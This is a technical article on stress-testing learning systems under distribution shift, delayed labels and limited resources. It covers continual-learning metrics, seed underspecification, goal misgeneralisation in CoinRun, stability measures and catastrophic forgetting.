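# Stress-testing learning systems with distribution shift, delayed feedback and limited resources

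## What a stress test of a learning system measures

A learning system is a model or agent together with the procedure by which it changes with experience. Examples include a spam filter that adjusts its weights whenever a user corrects it, and a language-model assistant with fixed weights that keeps notes from one job and consults them in the next. A stress test of such a system is an experiment that worsens one or more of its operating conditions by a controlled amount and measures how performance changes. The experimenter changes the data, delays the feedback, or limits a resource such as computation, memory, time or money.

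These tests exist because working systems often violate an assumption behind most of machine learning. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes the assumption that every example, including those the model meets later, is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. Data in use tend to arrive in long runs of one kind of case, then another. Ordinary training on such a sequence can produce catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier ability caused by later learning, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trace to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. A changed environment can also expose generalisation failure, which is poor or unintended behaviour on data unlike the training data, despite good results on data like it.

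### How a run proceeds

Many of these experiments use a stream, meaning data or tasks that arrive in order, each to be answered before the next appears. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, break one time step of a stream of images into five parts:

1. The stream delivers a batch of new images.
2. The model predicts a label for each of them.
3. Correct labels arrive for an older batch, the one from d steps earlier.
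4. The experimenter scores the new predictions against the true labels, which at this point serve only for scoring.
5. The model updates on the labelled images it has so far, and on the newer unlabelled ones if the method can use them, within a computational budget C.

When d is zero, the labels for the current batch arrive immediately, and the procedure is what *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) calls prequential or test-then-train evaluation. The system is tested on each item before it trains on that item. The score is easy to mistake for training accuracy, and a footnote in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) warns against this mistake.

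The score itself is online accuracy, the share of stream items answered correctly at the moment they arrive. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, write it as a running average. If $a_t$ is 1 when the model gets the next unseen item right and 0 when it does not, then

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\big((t-1)\,A_{t-1} + a_t\big).$$

Agents that act rather than label things need a broader measure. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes the average reward per time step over an unlimited horizon, subject to a limit on computation. Online accuracy is the special case in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

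### Three settings to turn

Distribution shift has more varieties than the other settings. A covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of inputs X, and in its pure form leaves P(Y|X), the rule that links inputs to correct answers Y, unchanged. Concept drift, in the narrow sense, changes that rule. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the first with a business whose customer base gradually changes, and the second with a tax authority whose idea of a compliant taxpayer changes when the law does. The terminology is not settled. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, and call a change in the rule "class drift". Cossu and colleagues call drift "virtual" when earlier answers stay valid and "real" when they do not.

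The distinction matters in practice because a system cannot detect a changed rule from its inputs if they look the same as before. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) notes that methods designed for a changed rule typically rely on feedback about the classifier's performance, while those designed for a changed mix of inputs can work without it. Other things being equal, late feedback should therefore do more harm under concept drift than under a pure covariate shift of similar size.

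Shifts also differ in speed. Webb and colleagues contrast an abrupt stock-market crash with a drawn-out recession. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists four patterns: sudden change at a precise moment, gradual change in which the new regime progressively replaces the old, incremental change through intermediate regimes, and the return of an earlier regime. These labels depend on unstated thresholds, such as how fast a change must be to count as sudden, so Webb and colleagues prefer numerical measures. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and end of the change, duration is the time between those points, and rate is how fast the distribution is moving at a given moment.

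Authors disagree about whether predictable change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses the term only for unpredictable change, which excludes a hot summer after a cool spring, but Webb and colleagues count the seasons as cyclical drift. An experimenter can use either definition, but on a stream with a regular cycle, a system can also do better by learning the cycle.

The delay d is the number of time steps between an input and the arrival of its correct answer. Botos and colleagues give the example of surgery patients, whose records can take weeks of checks before anyone can label them as recovery or complication. Because d is measured in steps rather than clock time, it means little without the batch size. With 128 images in a batch, a delay of 100 steps leaves the labels 12,800 images behind the inputs.

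The budget C is the same fixed limit for every system in the comparison. Botos and colleagues set one unit of C equal to the arithmetic needed for one backward pass (the calculation behind a weight update) through ResNet18, a small standard image network. The comparison is meaningful only with some limit of this kind. Hammoud and colleagues observe that with unlimited storage and computation, the ideal solution would be to retrain from scratch on everything.

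A stress test can also limit memory. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained their method on a stream of 20 image-recognition tasks and varied only the number of examples it could store. Final average accuracy was 0.487 with 200 stored examples, 0.579 with 1,280 and 0.654 with 5,120. More than half of the gain came from the increase to 1,280, which a test at a single memory size would not have shown.

### Scoring what remains and what went missing

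Online accuracy concerns the item now in front of the model. To find out what has become of older abilities, the experimenter keeps a separate test set for every task and goes back to all of them after each stage of training. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task j after training has run through task i, with T tasks in all. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define average accuracy and backward transfer, the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, as

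$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i} \qquad\qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big).$$

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the best score that the system ever had on a task, which need not be the score right after training on it. After stage k, forgetting on an earlier task j is

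$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} R_{l,j} - R_{k,j},$$

and the mean of this quantity over the k − 1 earlier tasks is the figure that experimenters usually report.

Suppose a system learns three tasks in turn and scores as follows, in percent.

| Test set | After training on A | After training on B | After training on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Task B | – | 88 | 70 |
| Task C | – | – | 85 |

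Final average accuracy is the mean of the last column: (50 + 70 + 85) / 3 = 68.3. Forgetting is 90 − 50 = 40 points on A and 88 − 70 = 18 on B, a mean of 29 points. Backward transfer is −29 because each task had its best score right after its own training. The two measures differ in size when training on a later task at first improves the score on an earlier one. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages. Forgetting, measured from the best score, is 0.3, while backward transfer, measured from the first score, is −0.2.

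A system that hardly learns can still get a low forgetting score, so plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things, needs a separate measure. A second system that scored 68.3 on every task at every test would match the final average of the system in the table and have zero forgetting, but it would never learn any task well. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add intransigence, which is the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data at once minus the accuracy of the system under test, both measured on the newest task. If the reference model reaches 90 on task C, the first system's intransigence is 5 points and the second's is 21.7. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, had the best intransigence scores.

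The result also depends on how the test question is posed. After a model has trained on five successive pairs of handwritten digits, a tester can tell it that an image is an 8 or a 9 and ask which, or ask it to choose among all ten digits. Chaudhry and colleagues call these multi-head and single-head evaluation, and consider the second much harder and closer to practice. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) also objects that the forgetting measure doesn't separate lost knowledge from confusion between old and new classes. A classifier that knows cats and then learns lynxes may start to mislabel some cats, and the measure counts every such error as lost knowledge.

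It also matters whether the lost ability was still worth having. Cossu and colleagues ran the same methods on two streams of handwritten digits. In one, new digits arrived two at a time, and the task was always to tell whether a digit was odd or even. In the other, all ten digits were present throughout, but the task kept changing, such as from telling whether a digit was odd or even to telling whether it was above four or a multiple of three. They scored the methods with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

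On the stream with new digits, plain training had a backward transfer of −0.77. Replay, which mixes stored past examples with new ones during training, improved that to −0.04 with a memory of only 500 images. On the stream with changing questions, backward transfer was still −0.85 with replay, compared with −1.00 for plain training. Replay was also worse than plain training at learning the current question, because the stored images had answers that contradicted the new ones.

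The second result is easy to misread, because the old test sets on that stream hold answers to questions that no longer apply, and the model gets no hint about which question a test set belongs to. A system that followed every change perfectly would therefore score as if it had forgotten catastrophically. Kumar and colleagues argue that forgetting information that never recurs is not "catastrophic", and they are surely right about a stream like this one. Their argument does not cover streams where an old question may return. An experimenter has to decide beforehand which old abilities still count, because a forgetting score is hard to interpret without that decision.

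### What to compare the score with

A system may score 53% under stress because of the stressor or because the task is hard. Running the same system on the same data with the stressor at zero shows how much of the shortfall the stressor caused. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained one network on 20 tasks, each with digits rotated by a different fixed angle. Its final average accuracy was 0.53 when it was trained on the tasks in order and 0.83 when the same data was shuffled, so training in task order lowered accuracy by 0.30.

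That control shows that most of the ordered run's shortfall was there before any forgetting could happen, which backward transfer alone would not reveal. Backward transfer was only −0.08, so the network averaged about 0.61 on each rotation right after training on it. One pass over a rotation was not enough for the network to learn it well. With five passes per task, the gap to the shuffled run grew to 0.46, backward transfer fell to −0.40, and forgetting explained most of the loss.

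Comparing a learning system with a frozen model, the same model with learning switched off, shows whether learning during the run helps. If the system that keeps adapting does worse than its frozen model, it has collapsed. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, made this comparison for test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model during use from unlabelled inputs alone. On long streams of artificially corrupted images, all but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than the frozen model. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the same problem on other kinds of shift. Without the frozen model, a researcher could mistake such a slow decline for the effect of a stream that was getting harder.

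A running average can hide a collapse in accuracy. If an adapting system gets 80% right for 900 steps and 10% for the next 100, its running average is still 73%, well above a frozen model that stays at 60%, even though the adapting system has become nearly useless. Scoring over a recent window avoids this. Cossu and colleagues use the last 1,000 items and restart the window at every change in the data.

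Simple baselines guard against another mistake, crediting a method with skill when its score comes from regularities in the stream. Hammoud and colleagues built a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and repeats the last label it received. On a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, it reached an online accuracy of 50%, compared with 0.01% for random guessing, because neighbouring photographs very often share a label. A second baseline, which trained only a network's last layer on the most recent data, reached 82% on the same stream. It retained almost nothing, however, and its accuracy on material from the whole stream was 5% at the end. Hammoud and colleagues propose measuring near-future accuracy instead, which scores the model on items just far enough ahead for the blind classifier to drop close to chance. By that measure, methods that preserve old information did better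 than those tuned to the latest items.

The baseline must have the same budget as the methods it is compared with. Botos and colleagues compared 12 methods that use unlabelled data with a naive one that waits for the late labels, and none of the 12 beat it when all were given equal computation. Press and colleagues' own baseline, which resets the model to its original state at regular intervals, matched or outperformed the more elaborate methods on every benchmark they considered. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* criticizes resetting because accuracy drops sharply right after each reset and the interval has to be chosen. A baseline that performs best on average may therefore still be too unsteady to deploy.

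Testing a system at one level of stress may not show how it responds at other levels, because the response need not be linear. Webb and colleagues generated 100 artificial streams of 300,000 items each, changed the underlying rule once in each stream by a chosen amount, and held everything else fixed. For a simple probabilistic classifier (naive Bayes), larger changes caused larger jumps in error and longer recoveries. For several methods based on decision trees, recovery time did not depend on the size of the change. One method with a built-in drift detector recovered faster from a complete change of rule than from a half change, perhaps because a complete change is easier to detect.

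The control run became indispensable when Webb and colleagues instead changed the mix of inputs and left the rule to be learned the same. For most of the tree learners, error jumped substantially straight away but later fell below what it would have been without the shift. In a longer version, they tested one of these learners on 1,000 pairs of streams, with and without the shift. A million items after the shift, its error was lower on the shifted stream in 126 pairs, lower on the unshifted stream in 75, and tied in the rest. The shift had made some rare combinations of inputs common, and the trees finally learned them. Webb and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their artificial data favoured trees. Even so, an experimenter who had watched only the first few thousand items after the shift would have concluded that it made the learners worse.

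### How it differs from other kinds of evidence

An ordinary held-out test measures how well a model does on new examples of the same kind as its training data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes a driving dataset with both an ordinary test and a shifted one. The model trains on street images from New York, then is tested on 9,834 other New York images and on 9,477 images from California. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the California images. A stress test can legitimately show that a stressor has little effect, at least at the level tried.

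An adversarial attacker searches for inputs that make a particular model fail, whereas a stress tester sets the change in conditions without regard to the model's weaknesses. Attacks can do much more damage, as a digit-learning experiment in *Out-of-distribution forgetting* (2023) indicates. When part of the image was covered in one class of training digits, accuracy on that digit fell from 92.9% to 51.9% by the end of the training sequence. When adversarial samples were used instead, it fell from 94.3% to 22.8%. Good performance under a moderate natural shift is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand an attack.

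A mathematical guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. It usually concerns regret, the shortfall against what the system could have achieved had it known the truth from the start. Classical results show regret per step shrinking to zero as experience accumulates. Kumar and colleagues explain that this ideal fits poorly here because regret typically persists when the world changes and computation is limited, and there may be no fixed truth to finish learning. There are also theorems about delayed feedback, but according to Botos and colleagues, most of that work concerns choosing among expert predictors and does not carry over to large image-classification problems. Stress tests can be run on those larger systems, but their results cover only the shifts, delays and budgets tested.

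## Trained models that score alike on the ordinary test and differ under shift

Developers usually run an ordinary held-out test before releasing a trained model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined whether it matters which model is used when several get the same score on that test. They studied image classifiers, medical models and language models, repeating each training procedure several times and changing only a detail such as the random seed, the number that determines a training program's arbitrary choices (the starting weights, for example). They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out score, then compared them on stress tests.

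A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. If those models behave differently under shift, the data and the model design do not settle how the released model will behave, because that also depends on the random seed used in training.

### Retraining the same model with another seed

In the image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection.

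They used two stress tests. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions, such as pixelation or simulated snow, to ImageNet's validation images at graded intensities. Experiments on test-time adaptation combine the same corruptions into long streams. ObjectNet consists of crowdsourced photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy across the model copies in percent, with the standard deviation in parentheses. The four corruptions are at their highest intensity.

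| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on clean images. On pixelated images, their accuracy varied about twenty times as much. A copy one standard deviation above the mean got 22% right, and a copy one below got 17%. A developer could not have used clean-image accuracy to pick out the better copies, because its correlation with accuracy on pixelated images was too weak to distinguish from zero. The same was true of the other corruptions, and doing well on one corruption did not predict doing well on another.

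The effect is sometimes small. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.2 points. It was probably more than chance (p = 0.002, compared with 0.203 on ImageNet), but few developers would care about a spread that small. The averages hide some of the difference, however. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the models are mostly wrong on ObjectNet, and two wrong answers can differ.

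The spread was wider in a language experiment. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times on the same text, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models. The task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured the gap between how similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and how similar it rated it to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this gap and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. That correlation was only weakly related to accuracy on the task (a rank correlation of 0.21), so a model did not need strong gender associations to do the task well. The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning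 seed, so a team that starts from someone else's pretrained model inherits the effects of the seed used to pretrain it.

The evidence from medical imaging is more limited. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test (p = 0.007), but there were only 287 images from that camera type. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied more than sampling noise would explain on one skin type (p = 0.03) but not on the other three examined. One such result out of four is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

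### Why training leaves the choice open

Training ranks models only by their errors on the training distribution. When many settings of the weights tie on that measure, nothing in the procedure favours the one that will hold up elsewhere, and arbitrary details break the tie. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an epidemic that has only two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. If S of N people are still susceptible and I are infected, the number of infected people changes at the rate

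$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}.$$

Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to $dI/dt = (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately.

Suppose one fit gives β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another gives β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both imply a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they match the early counts equally well. They diverge when susceptible people start to run out. The peak share of infected people in this model is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is 30% of the population for the first fit and 4.5% for the second. The fit a program returns depends on the value of D where it starts searching. More data from the same early weeks would not help much in choosing between the fits, but outside knowledge of how long patients stay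 infectious would.

A better-known failure occurs when using the wrong feature improves a model's score on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn markings around the lesions they judged cancerous. The best model on those data would use the ink, so every retrained copy should have the same defect. With underspecification, only some copies have a given defect, although all of them score alike on the ordinary test.

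The remedy also differs, because removing a feature that helps on the training data lowers ordinary accuracy, whereas choosing among models that score alike need not. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 hospital patients. They then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and the versions' scores diverged, which indicates that they had relied to different degrees on when and how staff ordered tests. In a preliminary trial, a version trained without any time stamps did equally well on the ordinary test.

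### An agent that keeps its skill and misses the coin

Retraining with new seeds doesn't reveal an ambiguity if the learning algorithm resolves it the same way every time, because all the retrained models then behave alike. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a failure of this kind with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

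Langosco and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that went for the coin and an agent that just went right would have earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random accessible places. Across several training seeds, the agent still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

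In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its capabilities under shift but earns little reward because it acts as though it were optimising something else. An agent that died or got stuck would show a capability failure instead. One formal definition compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. The agent has misgeneralised if its reward is low and the goal explanation gives the higher probability on average.

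They checked this definition on hand-built paths across a 20-by-20 grid. Paths to the goal's old location and paths to its new location both had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for paths that followed one memorised route and were otherwise random. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the evidence from CoinRun is behavioural.

"Go to the wall" could also explain that behaviour, because the coin had always been next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. Yet the network's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. The part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

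The raw score understates the failure. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a similar control, the rate at which a policy would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than such a policy would, even when training had always put it at the end, so the coin may have had some influence on their behavior.

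Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of the 100,000 levels had one, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin at test time, and larger shares helped further. In the other 98,000 levels the coin was at the right-hand end, so nearly all the information about which of the two to pursue came from the 2,000 randomized levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere at test time, so even the randomized levels need not cover every position.

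A little variety in training is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on location. Langosco and colleagues used a maze with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner as the reward, and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear during training. The agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a more efficient way to use rare informative levels. A second program chooses training levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. An agent that always heads for the corner has high regret on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the program picks those levels more often. In a similar cheese maze where only 1% of the underlying levels were informative, every version of this method led to the right behaviour, while ordinary random sampling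 failed. But in a game with keys and chests, one way of estimating regret failed to favour the informative levels. The program also needs some informative levels to choose from, so someone has to think of the relevant variation first.

### The smallest shift that causes a set loss

An experimenter can also decide how much loss would be unacceptable, then compute the smallest shift that would cause it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) argue in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* that this is easier to set up than choosing a shift first, because analysts can usually say what error or expense they would tolerate but not how large a shift to expect.

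They measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let P be the present distribution, R the cost (such as the expected error for a given type of person) and y the limit on average cost. The stability of the system is then

$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q \big\{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y \big\}.$$

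This is the distance from P to the nearest distribution Q under which the average loss reaches y. A larger distance means a more stable system.

Suppose two models predict who will need hospital care in a population that is 80% urban and 20% rural. Both have an average error of 10%, and the health service can tolerate any error below 15%.

| | Urban error | Rural error | Average error now | Rural share at which average error reaches 15% | Stability |
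|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 18% | 10% | 70% | 0.58 |
| Model B | 5% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 0.10 |

For model B, the last figure is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.10. The ordinary test does not distinguish the two models, but model B breaches the limit once the rural share doubles, while model A does so only when the share reaches three and a half times its present level.

Namkoong and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. They trained two standard classifiers, gradient-boosted trees and a random forest, to predict people's use of healthcare. The two were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, the year of the training data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. In their case studies, which also include a queueing system, the designs that were most stable by their measure kept performing well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

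A low stability score does not mean that a harmful shift is likely. The score reflects the most damaging direction, and a much larger shift in another direction could be harmless. In the example above, both models would improve if the urban share rose to 100%. The score also applies only to one trained model. In a theoretical analysis of simple random networks, D'Amour and colleagues constructed a small shift that tripled one network's error but barely affected another network with the same ordinary error and different random weights.

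Estimates of stability also become less reliable as the set loss y grows, because they depend on rare cases with high losses. Namkoong and colleagues derive the fastest rate at which any estimator's error can shrink as the sample size n grows. For losses with a tail like that of an exponential distribution with mean 1, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ when y is 2 but only as $n^{-1/4}$ when y is 4. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data when y is 2 and about 16 times as much when y is 4.

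The KL divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes cases that the old one never produces. The measure can therefore handle a changed mix of familiar cases but not CoinRun, where no standard training level had a moved coin. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) address this by allowing the data points and their weights to change at the same time. The experimenter sets a penalty for each kind of change. If the penalty for altering points is infinite, only reweighting remains, which gives the kind of measure that Namkoong and colleagues use.

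In a toy example with 200 points in two classes, Blanchet and colleagues computed the perturbation with the lowest total penalty that would raise a simple classifier's error rate from 1% to 30%. When the loss counts only right and wrong answers, the solution either leaves a point in place or moves it just far enough for the classifier to mislabel it. Restricting the changes to one input feature at a time identifies the features whose drift a developer should watch most closely. The results depend on the chosen penalties, so they can be used to compare two models only if the penalties are the same for both.

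### Whether ordinary accuracy already predicts accuracy under shift

Separate stress tests may add little if models that do better on the ordinary test usually also do better under shift, and there is good evidence that they do. In 2021 Miller, Taori and colleagues reported in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy under shift was strongly correlated with ordinary accuracy across a wide range of models. The pattern held on variants of ImageNet and on the satellite and wildlife-camera datasets in WILDS, among others, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a WILDS dataset of tissue images. D'Amour and colleagues accept that larger models and datasets have improved stress-test scores roughly in line with ordinary scores. In their own image results, BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on clean images and also did better on all four corruptions and on ObjectNet.

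These findings are compatible with the seed experiments. Miller and colleagues compared models that differed widely in ordinary accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so it could explain little of how they differed under shift. Ordinary accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing between a weak design and a strong one, but a poor guide when the candidates score about the same. A change of seed was unlikely to reverse the 36-point gap between BiT and ResNet-50 on pixelated images. But on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes in language models, the five pretrained copies of BERT differed by 3.35 points, more than the top six models on the public leaderboard did, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

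A developer also can't work out from a strong correlation alone how far accuracy will fall. ResNet-50 scored 75.9% on clean images, 60.7% with altered brightness and 9.1% with altered contrast. Someone has to run the shifted test on at least a few models before using ordinary accuracy to predict how the rest will score on it.

How well ordinary accuracy predicts performance under shift also depends on the type of shift. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they added spelling errors, ordinary accuracy partly predicted which copies did better, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.43. In the training data, sentences that share many words tend to follow from each other, but this shortcut doesn't work on another test, HANS, where the rank correlation was 0.07. A plausible explanation is that a model needs much the same skill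 to read misspelled sentences as clean ones, whereas it can do equally well on the ordinary test by using the shortcut or by understanding the sentence.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between benchmarks. It argues that if a shift properly tests for shortcuts, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the shift should not have a strong positive correlation, because shortcuts raise the first and lower the second. Most of the leading benchmarks it examined did show such a correlation, and it concludes that those benchmarks are poor tests of reliance on shortcuts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen and other colleagues, 2025) looks within standard shifted test sets and finds subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set,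 on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. A positive correlation over a whole test set can therefore hide the opposite pattern in a large part of it. Because the researchers searched for subsets with this property, the result doesn't show how often a natural shift would resemble one.

The objection therefore holds for many broad natural shifts but not for shifts that break a shortcut. CoinRun is an extreme case, since the agent was competent on the ordinary levels, where the correlation it relied on was perfect. The choice of test can affect the conclusions even among natural images. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation* generated a suite of stress tests from naturally occurring images and found that different criteria for including images led to different conclusions about the learning methods.

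In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial corruptions often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped most with natural shifts. Blanchet and colleagues cite studies of failure in the other direction, where models that coped with a changed mix of cases were still vulnerable to corrupted data. A developer who expects new cameras or new patient groups should therefore test on images from them, because a good score on ImageNet-C's corrupted images is weak evidence about either.

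## Forgetting and loss of plasticity over long sequences of tasks

A model that keeps training after its data change can adapt to the new conditions, but each update may damage what it learned earlier. McCloskey and Cohen published the best-known early demonstration in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Its score on the ones fell to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% within ten, and to zero within 15.

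People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. Their recall of the first pairs declined fairly slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it forgot the first list almost completely. The network could learn both lists when they were mixed together, so the forgetting came from the order of training and not from a lack of capacity.

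### How new learning overwrites old

A neural network keeps what it has learned in its connection weights, and different tasks use many of the same weights. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network produces an output for a training example.
2. The training program measures the error.
3. The program calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would change as each weight changes.
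4. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

The gradient is computed only on the current examples. If they all come from a new task, training will change weights that the old task needs whenever that helps with the new one.

A unit with three weights is enough to show forgetting. Suppose it multiplies three inputs by w₁, w₂ and w₃ and adds the results. Item A has inputs (1, 1, 0) and the correct answer 2. Item B has inputs (0, 1, 1) and the correct answer 6. Both items use w₂. Starting from zero, training on A raises w₁ and w₂ equally until both are 1. Training on B then raises w₂ and w₃ equally until the output for B is 6, which changes the output for A from 2 to 4.5.

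| Training | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Output for A (correct: 2) | Output for B (correct: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| A, then A and B together | −0.67 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2 | 6 |
| A, then B with an equal penalty for moving any weight | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A, then B with a penalty only for moving weights that A uses | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

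Some sets of weights work for both items, but training on B alone does not lead to them. In a real network, even a small change to the weights can radically disrupt earlier learning. French calls the places in weight space where this happens "weight cliffs".

A network that scores zero on old material may still retain some of it. The early studies counted an answer as remembered only if every output was within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured savings, the time a network saves when it relearns old material. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, though later work found cases of more severe forgetting. French describes a similar test on rats that had learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds. When the delay went back to 40 seconds, they adjusted no faster than they had to the change from 40 to 8. Rats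 that had learned both delays during the same period could switch between them rapidly.

### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

Replay mixes stored past examples with the new ones, so errors on old examples contribute to the gradient again. In the three-weight example, training on both items lowers w₁ and raises w₂ by the same amount, so the answer to A stays correct while the unit learns B.

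Early researchers used the term rehearsal for training a network on old examples along with new ones. They tried many ways of choosing the old examples, and according to French, all of them reduced forgetting. In 1995 Robins found a way to rehearse without keeping any old data. Before the new training starts, the experimenter feeds random inputs to the network, records its outputs, and later mixes these input-output pairs with the new examples. The pairs roughly describe the function that the network has learned. They reduce forgetting substantially, though less than real examples do.

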